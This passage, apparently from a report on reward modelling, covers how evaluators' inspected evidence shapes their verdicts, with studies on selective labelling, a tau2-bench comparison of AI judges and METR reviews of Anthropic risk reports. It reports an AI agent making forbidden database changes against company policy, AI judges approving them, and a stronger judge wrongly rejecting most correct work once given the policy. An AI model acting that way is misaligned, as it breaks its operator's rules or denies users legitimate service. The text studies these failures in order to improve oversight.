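Chae and colleagues used their method on notes that staff at a homelessness charity write after meeting clients. An untuned AI model classed about 1% of the notes as major milestones, compared with the experts' 4.6%. With optimised probabilities, the researchers needed 26–31% fewer expert labels than with random selection to estimate the effect of more frequent outreach on housing equally precisely. On votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the reduction was 37–48% in one setting. The aim in both cases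 was to estimate an average accurately, and a selection suited to that may not be the best for training a reward model.

Experts can also judge only part of an item. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divide a judgement into aspects and ask which of them a person should assess once an AI system has assessed them all. In the simplest case of their linear model, the value of asking about aspect $j$ is

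$$R_j = \beta_j^2 \,\operatorname{Var}(H_{j,\perp})$$

$H_{j,\perp}$ is the part of the person's assessment that the AI assessments don't predict, and $\beta_j$ is how strongly that part bears on the final verdict. A person is worth asking when people's scores vary but the AI gives nearly the same score to everything. A large gap between the person's scores and the AI's isn't enough to justify asking, because if an AI judge always scores readability one point too high, the developer can subtract the point.

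Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, with ten aspects per paper. Human assessments of three aspects, combined with AI assessments of all ten, predicted the average reviewer score almost as accurately as human assessments of all ten (the average error differed by at most 0.013 points). However, an AI system extracted the human assessments from existing reviews, so they are more closely tied to the final score than reviewers' answers to new questions would be. The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper, so the test gives little reason to prefer choosing aspects paper by paper.

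### Predicting the verdict after a full inspection

All these methods need someone to mark some verdicts as more careful than others. A reward model could use that information directly, by learning how approval depends on what the evaluator inspected. The version here is an illustration, not a published method:

$$q(x, y, e) = P(\text{approve} \mid \text{task } x,\ \text{output } y,\ \text{inspected evidence } e)$$

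The developer fits $q$ to past verdicts, each recorded with its own $e$. To score a new output, the developer computes $q(x, y, e_{\text{full}})$, the predicted verdict of someone who had inspected everything relevant. Verdicts from people who only read the code still help the model learn what people like about code, but their approval no longer counts as though they had run it.

Lang and Forré have published part of this idea. Their proposed reward model also scores outputs using more evidence than the evaluators had, but it relies on a learner to extend people's values to evidence those people never inspected. The method in the illustration needs less theory but more data, because some evaluators must have made the full inspection.

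The developer also has to decide what $e$ contains. If it contains the results of running the program, someone has to run each new program before the model can score it. If it contains only a label such as "ran the code", scoring takes less work, but the model has to predict from the code what a run would have shown, and it may miss the date fault for the same reasons that people do.

The prediction matches an informed judgement only under some demanding assumptions:

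- The record shows what evaluators inspected, not just what they could have opened, and they understood it.
- Every kind of output had some chance of a full inspection.
- Among outputs that look alike in the record, whether an evaluator inspected one fully had nothing to do with its hidden quality.
- The people who inspect fully have the same standards as those who don't, or the record identifies them so that the model can allow for the difference.

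### When people inspect what looks wrong

Reviewers naturally run the programs they distrust, which breaks the second and third assumptions. Suppose 80 of 100 programs look clean and 90% of those are correct, while the other 20 look suspect and 40% of those are correct. Reviewers run only the suspect programs, learn which are correct, and approve the other 80.

| | Programs | Correct | Approved in the data | Would be approved if run |
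|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look clean, not run | 80 | 72 | 80 (100%) | 72 (90%) |
| Look suspect, run | 20 | 8 | 8 (40%) | 8 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 80 | 88 (88%) | 80 (80%) |

Reviewers approved 40% of the programs they ran and 100% of those they didn't. A model whose only input is whether they ran a program would attribute the whole 60-point gap to running, and would predict 40% approval if they ran everything. The true figure is 80%. Running the clean programs would have lowered their approval by only 10 points.

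Giving the model a label for which programs look suspect doesn't solve this. Reviewers ran every suspect program and no clean one, so the model can't separate the effect of running a program from the effect of its looking suspect. It predicts 40% approval for a clean program after a run if it attributes the whole drop to running, and 100% if it attributes the drop to the suspicious appearance. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and more verdicts collected in the same way wouldn't show which is right.

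The developer can fix this by having reviewers also run a random tenth of the clean programs. Reviewers can still run anything they distrust, so the suspect programs have $\lambda = 1$ and the clean ones $\lambda = 0.1$. On average, reviewers run eight clean programs and find that 0.8 of them fail. Simply averaging the 28 programs they ran would give 54% approval, because suspect programs would be heavily over-represented. The formula above, with approval without a run as the cheap label, counts each failure among the clean programs ten times:

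$$\frac{80 - 0.8 \times 10 + 8}{100} = 80\%$$

This estimate has a standard error of about 8 points with 100 programs, which would fall below one point with 10,000. Developers can train a reward model with the same weights, so that each clean program that somebody ran counts as ten clean programs.

Developers can also randomise access. If a coin flip decides whether a program's results appear on the review page, the programs in the two groups will be alike on average, and so will the reviewers. But if reviewers have to click to see the results, comparing the two groups measures the effect of offering the evidence rather than seeing it. Comparing reviewers who click with those who don't would bring back the selection problem, because those who click may be more careful or may already doubt the program. Reviewers also need a reason to inspect the randomly chosen programs properly, which planted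 errors can provide.

The random inspections have to continue during training. A system trained on the resulting scores will write more programs that look clean, and the 90% figure may no longer hold for them. If reviewers went back to running only suspect programs, they would run fewer and fewer and wouldn't notice if the figure had changed.

### Evaluators with different evidence in the same test

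In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) classifies evaluators by the information they can access and compares their verdicts on the same work. The study uses 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle airline and shop requests. Some requests break the company's policy, so the agent should refuse them. In one conversation, the agent politely cancels a booking against policy. An AI judge that reads the transcript approves, but the benchmark's own scoring does not, because the final database doesn't match the correct one.

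The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it reread a conversation, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. Two people labelled 120 conversations without seeing any evaluator's verdict. They found 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database and 55 in which it had done everything correctly.

| Evaluator | Information | Forbidden changes approved (of 11) | Fully correct conversations rejected (of 55) |
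|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Transcript and actions | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | The same, plus the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Transcript and actions | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, plus the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | Whether a change should occur, and whether one did | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark scoring | Correct final database and required actions | 0 | 9 |

The simple rule was bound to catch all 11, because Im counted only cases where the agent had made a change that the benchmark didn't expect. The rule doesn't check whether an expected change was correct, so it missed 25 conversations where an expected change had the wrong content or timing. Someone also has to specify in advance which requests call for a change.

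The policy document hardly affected the weaker judge but made the stronger one reject most of the good work. A reward model that learned a single effect of "had the policy" from both judges would be wrong about each of them. The record therefore has to identify the evaluator as well as the evidence. The human labels are imperfect too. The two annotators, Im and a colleague, reached only modest agreement on whether the agent had followed the policy ($\kappa = 0.31$), even after discussing the criteria.

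Im also tested AI checkers that had to approve each change before the agent made it. One of them rejected a legitimate order change five times because it couldn't confirm the order's status. The status was at character 950 of the order record, but the software had passed on only the first 800 characters. Logging that the checker "had the order record" would have been misleading.

### What a reviewer can tell the public

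People who read a company's safety report can have the same problem as reviewers who get only the code. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Misalignment means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The review was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, whereas the public can read only a redacted one.

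Jurkovic and colleagues let readers account for this difference by stating what they had read, calling the review relatively lightweight, and disclosing that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. They also report changing none of their conclusions during the pre-publication review.

METR had much wider access for two publications in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of the report and extensive non-public data. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so METR published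 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers how far the conclusions depend on evidence they can't check.

### What to record with a judgement

Developers could keep a similar record of every verdict they train on. The table shows what it might include, using an invented review of the shop's customer program as an example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
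| Task and exact version of the output | Keep each customer's most recent record; program version 3 |
| Evaluator | Reviewer 12, who knows Python but not the shop |
| Evidence available | Code, full spreadsheet, button to run the program |
| Evidence inspected, as it reached the evaluator | All the code; first 50 rows of the program's output |
| Reason for this level of inspection | Random selection, with a probability of 10% |
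| What the evaluator thinks the program did | Kept the newest record for each customer |
| Verdict on each question | Correct: yes. Readable: yes. Secure: not checked |
| Time of the verdict | Before the owner used the list |
| Later outcome, and whether it was real or simulated | Real: 14 catalogues returned, December records missing |

Software can log most of these fields, though it can't tell whether the reviewer read the 50 rows on the screen. The selection probability is easy to store at the time but usually can't be reconstructed later. If reviewers can answer "not checked", approving the program's correctness doesn't also count as approving its security. Developers could ask a random sample of reviewers what the program did.
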